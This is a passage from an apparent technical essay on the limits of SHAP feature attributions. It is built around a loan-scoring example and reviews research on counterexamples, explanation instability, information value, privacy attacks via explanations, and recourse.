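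*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows that fixed references have the same problem as the averages in its example with two yes/no features. Here too, the model returns 1 whenever feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, the model returns 2 if feature 2 is on and 0 if feature 2 is off. Both features are on in the case to explain, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

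If the reference is an input with both features off, adding feature 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, but adding it after feature 2 lowers the output from 2 to 1. These changes average to 0, so feature 1 contributes 0. Adding feature 2 first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding it second changes nothing, so feature 2 contributes the average, 1. Feature 2 therefore gets the entire difference between the prediction and the reference, even though it is the irrelevant feature.

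In their 2026 preprint, Létoffé and colleagues address the possible objection that real models rarely have so few inputs and outputs. They present a continuous model of two real-valued features, in which the relevant feature contributes 0 and the irrelevant one contributes 0.5. They designed the model to produce this result, so it shows that continuous models can have the problem, but not how often they do. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* also leaves open how common the affected models are.

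Another objection is that relevance and SHAP measure different things, so they have no reason to agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a score of zero for a crucial feature will mislead people whatever the score is meant to measure. This is a fair criticism of presenting SHAP scores as general measures of importance, but it is weaker against a lender who says only that income accounts for 4 points of the difference from the average applicant.

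### The corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues instead propose a value function that gives a coalition 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. They prove that, with this function, a feature's score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. In the counterexample, feature 1 now contributes 1 and feature 2 contributes 0.

The corrected scores also suit classifiers. One of the group's examples has four classes, labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7. Ordinary SHAP averages these labels as if they were quantities, so renumbering the classes can change the contributions. The corrected scores depend only on whether the predicted class stays the same.

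For a numerical score, however, the correction discards information that many people want. Suppose the lender rejects everyone who scores above 50. The first applicant's debt ratio of 60 doesn't guarantee a rejection, because the lender would accept someone with that debt ratio and an income of 80. Her income doesn't guarantee it either, because the lender would accept someone who earns 40 and has no debt. The two together do, so each gets a corrected score of 0.5, and postcode gets 0. These scores identify the features that matter for the rejection, but they don't show that debt ratio accounts for 15 of the 19 points above the average. They are also never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

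Corrected scores can be hard to compute, because checking a guarantee may involve a huge number of possible inputs. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler fix, which runs SHAP on a yes/no function instead of the model. The function indicates whether an input gets the same prediction as the case to explain. They tested this on six small decision trees already known to cause problems. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. But the simpler fix is not guaranteed to work, because SHAP can produce the same error with yes/no functions.

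The 2026 preprint compares SHAP with *nuSHAP*, a tool that estimates the corrected scores. For complex models, nuSHAP checks guarantees only against a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues ran both tools on ten tabular data sets and a set of handwritten digit images. They measured how well the two rankings of the top five features agreed, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Average agreement ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a small iris flower data set.

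They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is hard to reconcile with the result for irises. The comparison shows that the choice of value function can completely change a ranking, but it shows which ranking is better only if one already accepts relevance as the standard.

Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in published discoveries. They reply that popularity is no substitute for rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. A record of useful discoveries is some evidence that the scores can guide people well, but it doesn't refute the counterexamples, because a method can be useful on average and still mislead people about a particular prediction.

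### Running the explanation again

People who agree on a value function can still get different contributions for the same applicant. Many SHAP programs compare the applicant with a random sample of reference cases, called the *background*, because using all of them would take too long. Each new sample changes the reference slightly, which can change the contributions. This variation is separate from the disagreement between attribution methods.

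The preprint *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whom a model confidently rejects for a loan. One run of SHAP lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run, with the same model and applicant, instead lists her savings, checking account and credit history.

Hwang and colleagues measured how often explanations change when either the background or the trained model changes. They used four data sets about income, credit and diabetes, and several types of model. In one test, they kept the trained model fixed and explained each case five times, using a different background of 100 cases each time. In another, they retrained the model and kept the explanation settings fixed. They compared the top three features in every pair of runs and counted how often the lists differed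 by more than a threshold based on randomly perturbed rankings.

The results were least stable under new random backgrounds for a neural network called FT-Transformer. On a large credit data set, 49% of its comparisons exceeded the threshold, compared with 24% to 30% on the other three data sets. The top feature changed in 42.9% of comparisons there, but on the two smallest data sets the usual top feature kept first place in about 96% to 97% of runs.

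The contributions moved much less than the rankings. On the researchers' measure of numerical distance, almost no comparisons exceeded the corresponding threshold. If two features contribute 0.051 and 0.050, a tiny change can reverse their order. A lender that gives applicants only a ranked list hides how close the numbers are, so it should at least rerun the explanation and report near-ties.

Replacing the random background with a fixed summary does not necessarily help. Hwang and colleagues tried K-means, which groups similar cases and uses the centre of each group as a reference. Repeated runs agreed much better with one another, but because the summary had changed the reference, they often disagreed with explanations that used all the training data. For decision trees on the large credit data set, 89% of comparisons with the full-data explanation exceeded the threshold for disagreement,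 compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement than new backgrounds on the small data sets, and less on the large ones. The experiment did not fully separate these two sources of disagreement, because the programs also sampled coalitions at random in ways the researchers could not always control. It also did not isolate the effect of correlated features.

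*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), another preprint, examines correlated features. The three independent researchers study rankings of features by global importance, not explanations of single predictions. They report that retraining produced unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They consider this a low estimate because their test would miss many unstable pairs of features.

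The example with the copied feature shows why this happens. Since the two features are always equal, training could produce a model that uses only the first or one that uses only the second, and both would make identical predictions. The marginal contributions would be 0.5 and 0 for one model, and 0 and 0.5 for the other. Explanations that describe both models correctly must therefore rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that when features are interchangeable in this way, no method can rank all of them, describe each model correctly and give the same ranking after retraining.

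They propose training many models and averaging the attributions, and report that with at least 25 models, rankings reverse less than 1% of the time. In the copied-feature example, averaging over equal numbers of the two models gives 0.25 and 0.25, the same as the conditional version. This tie is a reasonable description of what the data can show. But if a lender used only one of those models to reject an applicant, the average would misdescribe how that model produced her score.

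## Whether attributions add information to the feature values

A loan officer who has an applicant's form, the lender's formula and the pool averages could calculate the feature contributions by hand. It therefore isn't obvious that the contributions can add anything to what the officer already has.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that attributions add nothing for an ideal decision-maker. The proof covers any explanation computed from the features and the prediction, but its assumptions are strict, and real officers and auditors rarely meet all of them.

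### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing

Guo and colleagues describe a decision by its possible actions, the unknown state of the world, and a score for each combination of the two. For a loan, the officer can lend or refuse, and the applicant will or won't default. An ideal officer knows how often each state goes with each set of information she might see. She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the action with the best expected score. If R is the average score she achieves, X the features, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, the result is

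R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses David Blackwell's theorem about *garbled* signals. One signal is a garbling of another if it can be produced from the other signal alone, perhaps with random noise unrelated to the truth. Suppose a clerk reads the application form and writes "high debt" on a note. The note is a garbling of the form. An officer who has the form doesn't need the note, because she could write it herself and can also use details the clerk left out. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains that garbling can never raise the expected score in any decision problem.

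Guo and colleagues apply the theorem in both directions. An officer who has the features, the prediction and the explanation can ignore the explanation, so having all three is worth at least as much as having only the features and the prediction. The reverse also holds, because an officer who has only the features and the prediction can run the explanation method herself. The two sets of information are therefore worth the same.

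The same reasoning makes the prediction redundant. If an ideal officer can see every feature the model uses, then R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), and she doesn't need the model. So a lender that pays for a model has already accepted that its officers aren't ideal.

The proof has three premises:

1. The explanation is a function of the features and the prediction.
2. The agent knows how the features and the prediction relate to the outcome.
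3. The agent reasons perfectly.

### When reasoning is limited

A calculation can be useful to someone who couldn't have done it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. In standard information theory, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the decrypted ones, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But a person can predict the plans only from the decrypted text. The paper therefore defines *usable information* as how much a signal improves the predictions of an observer with a limited set of prediction methods. Processing a signal can increase its usable information, although it can't increase information in the standard sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar argument about observers with limited computing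 time.

Attributions can create usable information. For example, suppose borrowers default if exactly one of two yes/no facts about them is true, and all four combinations are equally common. A hurried loan officer reads only the row for one fact on her screen. The feature value in that row doesn't help her, because half of borrowers default whether it is "yes" or "no". Now suppose a model has learned the rule and outputs 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value in that row is +0.25 for every borrower who will default and −0.25 for every borrower who won't, so she can predict default from its sign alone.

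The prediction would also have settled it, and more directly. A contribution improves on the features and the prediction together only if it helps the officer decide when to trust the prediction. Suppose she knows that the first applicant paid off a large loan last week, so the debt ratio of 60% is out of date. She can see from the +15 that most of the gap between 64 and the average depends on that figure. If she were busy, she might not have worked this out from the form, though an ideal officer would have.

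Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited agent who might benefit from attributions. One works from a blurred version of the features and may find the contributions easier to use. The other has accurate beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action, and can check whether the features with large contributions are the ones she expects to matter. These accounts describe how attributions could help, but don't show that they help people in practice.

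### When the outcome is unfamiliar

Unlike the ideal agent, a new loan officer doesn't know how often applicants with each combination of features default. If she has reason to think the model is accurate, a contribution of +15 from a high debt ratio suggests that applicants with high debt defaulted more often in the lender's past data. She could use that lesson later when judging an applicant without the model.

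An officer who knows nothing about lending or the model's record is worse off. Guo and colleagues point out that such a person has no basis for judging whether a prediction or its explanation is right. She could benefit only if the explanation included direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that, without assumptions about what people already understand, people may learn from explanations where the model's answer changes, but not where the true answer changes or where the model makes mistakes.

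### When the model is unknown

An explanation is a function of the features and the prediction only if the model is fixed. In *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) write an explanation as a function of the model, the input and any extra resources, such as reference data. So a reader who doesn't know the model can't compute the explanation from the features and the prediction.

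Suppose a second lender ignores income and debt and looks up each applicant's risk score by postcode. The score for postcode 4127 is 64, and the average over the same pool of applicants is 45. The first applicant gets the same prediction from both lenders, but her features' contributions to it are completely different.

| | Feature value | Contribution, loan formula | Contribution, postcode model |
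|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 thousand | +4 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | 60% | +15 | 0 |
| Postcode | 4127 | 0 | +19 |
| Prediction | | 64 | 64 |

Suppose an auditor thinks the two models equally likely and has to say which one produced her score. He will be right half the time if he has only her feature values and the prediction, but every time if he also has the contributions. This is consistent with the proof, because the contributions here depend on which model produced the score, and the features and the prediction don't determine that.

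Retrained models can differ in the same way, as in the copied-feature example. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term *decision-basis multiplicity* when models perform about equally well and make the same decision about a case, but associate that decision with different features. Different attributions aren't conclusive evidence that two models work differently, as the paper also notes.

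The auditor could identify the model without attributions if he could test more applicants. Someone with the same income and postcode but no debt would score 34 with the loan formula and 64 with the postcode model. Attributions can make this much faster. If he knows that a model is linear and has the pool averages, he can calculate the weights from one applicant's row, which are 4 / (40 − 50) = −0.4 for income and 15 / (60 − 30) = 0.5 for the debt ratio. If postcode has no effect, he can then use her prediction to calculate the starting constant of 50. He would need at least three applicants to work out the same formula from predictions alone.

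In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied how to copy a model using its gradients, which show how quickly the output changes with each input feature. For a linear model, the gradient at any single input is the full list of weights. For one type of neural network with a single hidden layer, they proved that gradients reduce the number of queries needed to copy the model by roughly a factor of the number of input features. They also copied image classifiers. For one that reads handwritten digits, Oksuz and colleagues report that 10 gradient queries were enough to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries using ordinary labels. Milli and colleagues present this as a risk for companies that want to keep their models secret, but it also shows how much an explanation can reveal about a model.

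Whether attributions add information therefore depends on the question. For a question about the case, such as whether the first applicant will repay, attributions can help a reader who has her features and the prediction only by making up for limits in the reader's knowledge or reasoning. For a question about the model, such as whether the lender scores people by postcode, even a perfect reasoner can learn something from them. Some practical questions involve both the case and the model. For example, an officer who knows that postcodes predict default poorly should rely less on the 64 if it came from the postcode model.

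### Recovering feature values from contributions

A reader who has the loan formula's weights and averages can also work backwards from the attributions, recovering the first applicant's income as 50 + 4 / (−0.4) = 40 and her debt ratio as 30 + 15 / 0.5 = 60. The reader can't recover her postcode, because every postcode contributes 0. With the postcode model, the +19 narrows her address down to postcodes with a score of 64, but the reader can't recover her income or debt ratio.

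This matters because some reports show contributions without the feature values, and a company might assume such a report is safe to share. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values from a linear regression allow exact recovery of the inputs. Recovery isn't always possible for other models. In the example with two yes/no facts, a borrower with only the first fact and a borrower with only the second both get contributions of +0.25 and +0.25, so nobody could tell them apart from their contributions.

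In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested how well an attacker could recover inputs from the feature contributions of more complex models. The attacker submits his own cases to an explanation service and trains a neural network to predict their feature values from the contributions. He then runs the network on another customer's contributions, which he might find in a social media post. Luo and colleagues trained models on public data and tested the attack with explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. With 100 queries, the reconstructed values were off by about 10% of each feature's range on average. A second attack, which required no data about the population, recovered at least 30% of the features with an average error of 14%.

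In one comparison on census income data, the first attack recovered feature values from Shapley values with an average error of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing values at random from the population gave an error of 0.193, but this is a weak baseline, since always guessing the median would have had a smaller error. The attack recovered far less from LIME, where its error was 0.188.

As in the loan formula, features that mattered more to the model were easier to recover. In artificial data with three important features and nine random ones, the errors were 0.04 to 0.06 for the important features and about 0.12 to 0.13 for the random ones. Withholding the contributions of less important features therefore protects the values that were already hardest to recover. When Luo and colleagues released only the most important 20% of contributions, the attack recovered those features about as accurately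 as before. A revised version of the paper withdraws a theorem because of an error in its proof, but the experiments don't depend on that theorem.

Omitting a sensitive feature from the model may not keep it private. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Duddu and Boutet, who inferred traits such as race and sex from attributions even when the model didn't receive those traits as inputs, because other features were correlated with them. A lender should therefore treat an applicant's attributions as personal data, even if it has removed the column of feature values.

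### Measuring what an explanation is worth

Guo and colleagues propose three measures of an explanation's value for a particular decision. For example, suppose half of all loan applicants default, and a decision scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ideal agent who sees the features makes the right decision for 80% of applicants. An ideal agent who sees only the loan officers' unaided decisions is right for 65%, the same as the officers themselves. With attributions, the officers are right for 68%.

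| Measure | What it compares | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | An ideal agent with the features and one who knows only the overall default rate | 80% − 50% = 30 points |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal agent with the features and one who sees only people's unaided decisions | 80% − 65% = 15 points |
| Behavioural value | People with the explanation and people without it | 68% − 65% = 3 points |

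The first name is slightly misleading, because the theoretic value depends on the features and the decision, not on the explanation. It is the same for a SHAP chart as for no explanation at all. Guo and colleagues intend it as an upper limit. If an ideal agent gains little from seeing the features, no explanation of them can be expected to help much. The human-complementary value measures how much of that potential people haven't already used. Officers may also know things that aren't among the features, for example from an interview. The upper limit then has to include the information in their own decisions.

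Guo and colleagues also compared explanations by calculating how much an ideal agent could gain from each one alone when deciding whether to perform a biopsy. They used hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score achievable without information about the patient. SHAP and LIME alone provided less gain than examples of similar patients, and every explanation provided much less than the X-rays and other patient data.

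They then reanalysed two earlier experiments with people. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. Heatmaps highlighting words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

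Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 0.07, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.10. Random highlights contain no information about which words the model used, so much of the benefit of the real heatmaps may not have come from attribution. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or take the model's advice more often. The intervals for real and random heatmaps overlap, so the advantage of the real ones could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

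In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The behavioural values of four kinds of explanation ranged from −0.02 to +0.01. Explaining both possible answers for beer reviews had the worst result, slightly reducing accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that almost none of these explanations contained information that people's own decisions lacked, and they argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing results. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known. The random heatmaps also show that people's accuracy can improve for reasons largely unrelated to an explanation's content.

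In their last test, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments, then randomly assigned one of them to each test text. The task was to decide from the input text and the model's continuation whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described one to five patterns found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns.

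Because the assignment was random, the input text alone did not indicate which model had continued it. If the patterns came from the assigned model's own activity, they could contain information missing from both texts, as the contributions did in the two-lender example. Then the proof would not apply, and even an ideal judge could benefit from the explanation.

One or two patterns did not improve accuracy. Three raised it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04. An ideal agent would have gained almost nothing after the third pattern, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the judges did not use all the available information. But the language model Qwen3-14B made every judgement and had also written the descriptions of the patterns, so human auditors might use the same descriptions better or worse.

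## What a contribution does not say about changing a feature

The first loan applicant's debt ratio added 15 points to her risk score, so she will probably expect a lower score if she pays off some debt. With the loan formula, she is right, because cutting her debt ratio from 60 to the average of 30 would remove all 15 points. The same reasoning fails for her income, which added 4 points because it is low. Lowering it from 40 to 30 would raise her score further, from 64 to 68.

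The sign of a feature's contribution doesn't show whether to raise or lower the feature. In a linear model, a reader also has to know whether the feature's value is above or below average, and in a nonlinear model even that isn't enough.

### Two models with one feature

Suppose a lender's model uses only the debt ratio. It gives a score of 60 to applicants with ratios of 40 or more and 20 to everyone else. Half of the applicants are in each group, so the average score is 40. An applicant with a debt ratio of 60 scores 60, which is 20 above the average, so her debt ratio contributes +20.

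If she cuts the ratio to 45, her score stays at 60. If she cuts it to 39, her score falls by 40, twice the contribution. No debt ratio would lower it by exactly 20.

A small contribution can mislead people too. Suppose another model uses only the number of existing loans and gives scores of 20, 40 and 60 to people with no loans, one loan and two loans. If the three groups are equally common, the average score is 40, so a person with one loan gets a contribution of 0. Yet paying off that loan would lower the score by 20, and taking out another would raise it by 20.

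These examples involve no interactions, correlated features or sampling error. With one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction, and the marginal and conditional versions are equal. The problem is that a contribution measures the difference between the applicant's score and other people's scores, while she wants to compare her score with what it would be after a change.

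### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem affects a whole family of methods. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test, in which the reader uses the contributions to choose between two claims about the model, for example that cutting the debt ratio by five points would lower the applicant's score, or that it wouldn't.

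The *sensitivity* of a rule for choosing is how often it gives "yes" when the cut would work, and its *specificity* is how often it gives "no" when the cut wouldn't. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, and the two rates add up to 100% for any such guesser. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for the methods and models they cover, no rule for reading the contributions can guarantee a higher total.

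The proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies to methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models. The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't complete. The proof also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

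An example with two lenders shows why the theorem holds. The first lender uses the model with the step at a debt ratio of 40. The second has the same pool of applicants, but its model gives a score of 60 to applicants with ratios of 58 or more and 35 to the rest. A fifth of the applicants have ratios of at least 58, so the second model's average score is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 35 = 40. An applicant with a ratio of 60 therefore gets the same score and the same contribution, +20, from both lenders.

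| Debt ratio | Score, step at 40 | Score, step at 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (now) | 60 | 60 |
| 55 (after the cut) | 60 | 35 |
| Contribution now | +20 | +20 |

A reader who sees only the +20 has to give the same answer for both lenders. If he answers "yes" with probability p, he is right with probability p about the lender whose score falls and with probability 1 − p about the other. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if he were guessing. The contribution can't distinguish the lenders because it depends on the average, which includes scores far from the applicant's position. In a rich enough set of models, a change near the applicant can always be offset somewhere else.

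The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the set, so SHAP may still be useful in some cases. It doesn't establish how well a rule would do on the models that lenders use. Linear models are an exception to the theorem because their contributions can reveal the weights. A reader who knows more about the model can also do better. For example, someone who knows that a lender's score never falls as debt rises also knows that cutting debt can't hurt, though not whether a particular cut is large enough.

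Researchers had already seen many failures of attribution methods in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the user defines the exact question and then runs the model on changed inputs. For the two lenders, a single extra run at a debt ratio of 55 answers the question. Questions about a range of changes take more runs. These take little computation for most tabular models, but they could take a lot for a large network, or be expensive on a service that charges for each prediction.

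### Why good advice has to jump

A method designed to give advice could avoid this theorem by giving up completeness. It would still face a different problem, which *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) identified. The paper is about *recourse*, a change that a person can make to get a different decision from the model.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* considers two desirable properties of an attribution. An attribution is *recourse sensitive* if it points towards a sufficient change whenever one is within a person's reach. It is *robust* if it changes gradually as the input does, so that people with nearly identical data get nearly identical advice. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on what the person wants and can change, there is always a continuous model for which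 no attribution method has both properties.

Van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired one of the paper's examples. In it, a program rejects photos with too little contrast. If x is the average brightness of the person minus that of the background, the contrast is x². The paper also uses this function to explain its proof.

Suppose somebody can change x by at most 2 in either direction and needs to raise the contrast by at least 2. If x is above 0.5, they have to increase it. At x = 1, for example, moving up to 3 raises the contrast from 1 to 9, but moving down to −1 leaves the contrast at 1. If x is below −0.5, they have to decrease it. Between −0.5 and 0.5, either direction works.

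The attribution must therefore be positive above 0.5 and negative below −0.5. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point could have succeeded by moving in either direction, but the attribution indicates neither.

*SmoothGrad*, a method that averages the model's slope over slightly altered inputs, changes continuously with the input, so it fails in this way. It gives 2x, which is zero when x is zero. By contrast, counterfactual explanations, which point to the nearest input that gets the desired result, always provide recourse when it is within reach, but their advice can reverse after a tiny change in the data.

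Fokkema and colleagues also tried several methods on two rejected photos, either of which would have been accepted with a darker background. For one photo, the gradient-based methods and one version of LIME pointed in a useful direction, but SHAP and the other version of LIME did not. For the other photo, every method gave a flat, unhelpful map. Two photos are too few to show how common such failures are. However, the conflict arises whenever one direction works for some people, the opposite direction works for others, and the two groups overlap. Fokkema and colleagues therefore expect it in most models more complicated than a linear one, including decision trees and neural networks.

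They discuss several ways round the result:

- **Accept jumps at rare inputs.** The inputs where two directions are equally good may be rare, but many people can be close to one, and a small change in their data could reverse their advice.
- **Use a very simple model.** The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a *convex* region, which means that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Each rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, and the direction towards it changes gradually.
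- **Explain different features.** A model that is nonlinear in its original inputs may be linear in more abstract features computed from them.
- **Give several options.** A set of directions can include both "brighter" and "darker", so the explanation doesn't have to jump between them.

Giving several options seems the most practical approach for a lender. A lender that rejects scores above 50 could tell the first applicant that she would qualify with a debt ratio of 32 or an income of 75 thousand. Her contributions of +15 and +4 contain neither figure. If a method has to give up one of the two properties, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, since the purpose of recourse is to help people change the decision.

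### Counting the changes that work

Lenders who have to give reasons for a refusal often list the features with the largest contributions. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rejected applicant whose SHAP list contains late payments, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), age and number of dependents. Changing credit utilisation alone would not lead to approval, and the applicant can't change the other three. Changing either monthly income or the number of credit lines could lead to approval, but neither is on the list.

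They propose ranking features by *responsiveness* instead, which is the share of possible changes to a feature that would produce the desired prediction. The calculation excludes impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and includes unavoidable side effects, such as getting older while building a longer account history.

One of their examples is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. The guarantor feature scores 1 because the only possible change, adding a guarantor, would get her approved, and age scores 0.

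Cheon and colleagues tested the approach on three public sets of credit data. For each rejected applicant, they listed up to four features and checked whether changing any of them alone could reverse the decision. The results for logistic regression, as percentages of rejected applicants, were:

| Data set | Some single feature could reverse the decision | SHAP list includes such a feature |
|---|---|---|
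| HELOC (home equity credit) | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% |

On the HELOC data, 77.3% of SHAP lists contained no feature that could reverse the decision on its own, partly because 59% of rejected applicants had no such feature. SHAP listed one for slightly more than half of the applicants who had one. It failed completely on the German data, which is harder to justify.

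Removing unchangeable features before choosing the top four helped, but most lists still had no useful feature. On the HELOC data, it raised the share of lists with a useful feature from 22.7% to 29.7%. On the German data, where only 9 of the 36 features can be changed, it raised the share from zero to 34.9%.

Among the rejected HELOC applicants, 22.2% had no route to approval, and another 36.8% could have been approved only by changing two or more features together. SHAP still gave everyone four reasons. These may have been accurate reasons for the scores, but an applicant could easily have mistaken them for advice.

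Lists based on responsiveness contained only useful features, which was to be expected because the researchers chose the features by the same standard they used to judge the lists. The rate at which SHAP missed an existing option is more informative.

The size of a responsiveness score also depends on which changes count as possible. Suppose the first applicant's debt ratio can be any whole number from 0 to 100. Of the 100 values other than her current 60, the 33 from 0 to 32 would get her approved, so the score is 0.33. If her income can be any whole number of thousands up to 100, its score is 0.26, and debt ratio ranks first. If the income limit is 200 thousand instead, income scores 0.63 and ranks first, although nothing about her or the model has changed. A score of zero is more dependable, because it stays zero when more changes are ruled out.

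Cheon and colleagues point out that knowing which feature can change a decision isn't enough without knowing how much to change it and in which direction. They trained another model on the Give Me Some Credit data without dividing the numerical features into categories. One applicant, who was using 99% of her available credit, would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another earned 4,100 a month and could get approval by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581. SHAP listed monthly income for 48.1% of rejected applicants, but changing it alone could reverse the decision in only 20.6% of those cases.

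### The model, the outcome and the person

All of these tests are about the model's output. An applicant who follows advice also has to be able to make the suggested change, and she may care whether it would make her better able to repay. Any one of these three things can be true of a change without the others.

With the lender that scores people by postcode, moving to a different area could lower the first applicant's score without making her any more likely to repay the loan, and she may not be able to afford the move. A pay rise could make her more likely to repay, but her score from this lender would stay at 64.

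The distinction can matter more in medicine. Suppose a model predicts a higher risk of complications for patients who take a certain drug, because doctors prescribe it to sicker people. Deleting the drug from a patient's record would lower the predicted risk, but taking the patient off the drug could increase the real risk.

Running the model on a changed record can show whether its output would change. Finding out whether the change would cause the patient to do better requires an experiment or defensible assumptions about how the drug works. A contribution provides neither, even if it describes the model perfectly. Whether a person can make a change depends on facts about her life that may not be in the data, such as whether she could get a better-paid job.

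Advice that is correct for the model can also harm the people who follow it. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, conclude that recourse in its current form is "not reliably beneficial". For example, an applicant who lowers her score to exactly 50 receives a loan, but she may default if the change hasn't made her better able to repay.

Even the claim about the model's output can stop being true. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants follow the same advice, they change the data the lender later uses to refit its model. If enough risky borrowers move to the postcodes with low scores, those postcodes will stop predicting repayment, and the new model may reject people who moved there. A lender that tells an applicant what to change should therefore also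 tell her how long the offer will remain valid.

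## When to use feature values and when to use contributions

The first loan applicant may need to correct the lender's record of her debt ratio rather than change the ratio itself. Suppose she said "sixteen" and the clerk typed 60. To find the mistake, she needs the feature value, which she can compare with her bank statements without knowing the formula. Her contribution of +15 wouldn't help, because an applicant whose debt ratio really is 60 would get the same contribution. With the correct ratio, her score would be 50 − 16 + 8 = 42 instead of 64.

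Other tasks call for contributions, and a few can use either.

### Faulty records and faulty models

A lender with thousands of doubtful records might use contributions to decide which to check first. An error in postcode can't affect any score, while an error of 10 in the debt ratio changes the score by 5 points. But sorting records by the size of their contributions would put some serious errors last. If somebody's debt ratio is 10 but is recorded as 30, the wrong value equals the average and contributes 0. The record would be checked last, even though correcting it would lower the score by 10 points.

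Contributions are more useful when the records are accurate and the model is at fault. One common fault is a feature that *leaks* the answer, which means that it contains information about the outcome that nobody will have when the model makes its predictions. Suppose a lender trains a model on past borrowers, and one column shows whether the lender ever sent the borrower a collection letter. Lenders send these letters after missed payments, so the column predicts default very well. The resulting model is:

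risk score = 20 + 0.2 × debt ratio + 60 × collection letter

where the last feature is 1 for borrowers who received a letter and 0 for the rest. The average debt ratio is 30, and 10% of past borrowers received a letter. For a past borrower with a debt ratio of 60 and a letter, the debt ratio contributes 0.2 × 30 = +6 and the letter contributes 60 × 0.9 = +54.

This borrower's feature values look correct, since he did receive a letter. The contribution shows that the model depends heavily on the letter, and someone who knows how the lender keeps its records can spot the problem. The analyst has to look at past borrowers, though, because new applicants have never received a letter. The feature therefore contributes 60 × (0 − 0.1) = −6 for all new applicants, which looks harmless.

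Comparing each raw feature with the outcomes would also have exposed this leak, before anybody trained a model. Contributions have a clearer advantage when the leak comes from a combination of features, or when the analyst wants to know whether a particular model uses it. But contributions can also understate a leak. If the table also includes the date of the letter and the fee for sending it, the model may rely partly on each of the three columns, so none will stand out as much.

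### Grouping similar cases

Analysts often group similar cases into *clusters*, but raw feature values are a poor measure of the distance between cases when their units differ. Suppose a lender records income in thousands. One person has the first applicant's debt ratio but an income of 60, and another has her income but a debt ratio of 40. Each differs from her by 20. If the lender recorded income in single units of currency instead, the income difference would become 20,000, and debt would have almost no effect on the clusters. Measured in contributions, the differences are 8 points for income and 10 for debt, whatever the units.

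Lundberg and colleagues proposed clustering cases by their SHAP values, a method they called *supervised clustering*, because raw features have different units. Standardising the raw features would also solve this problem, but it would give an irrelevant feature as much influence as an important one. With marginal contributions, a feature that the model doesn't use has a contribution of zero in every case, so it doesn't add to the distance between cases.

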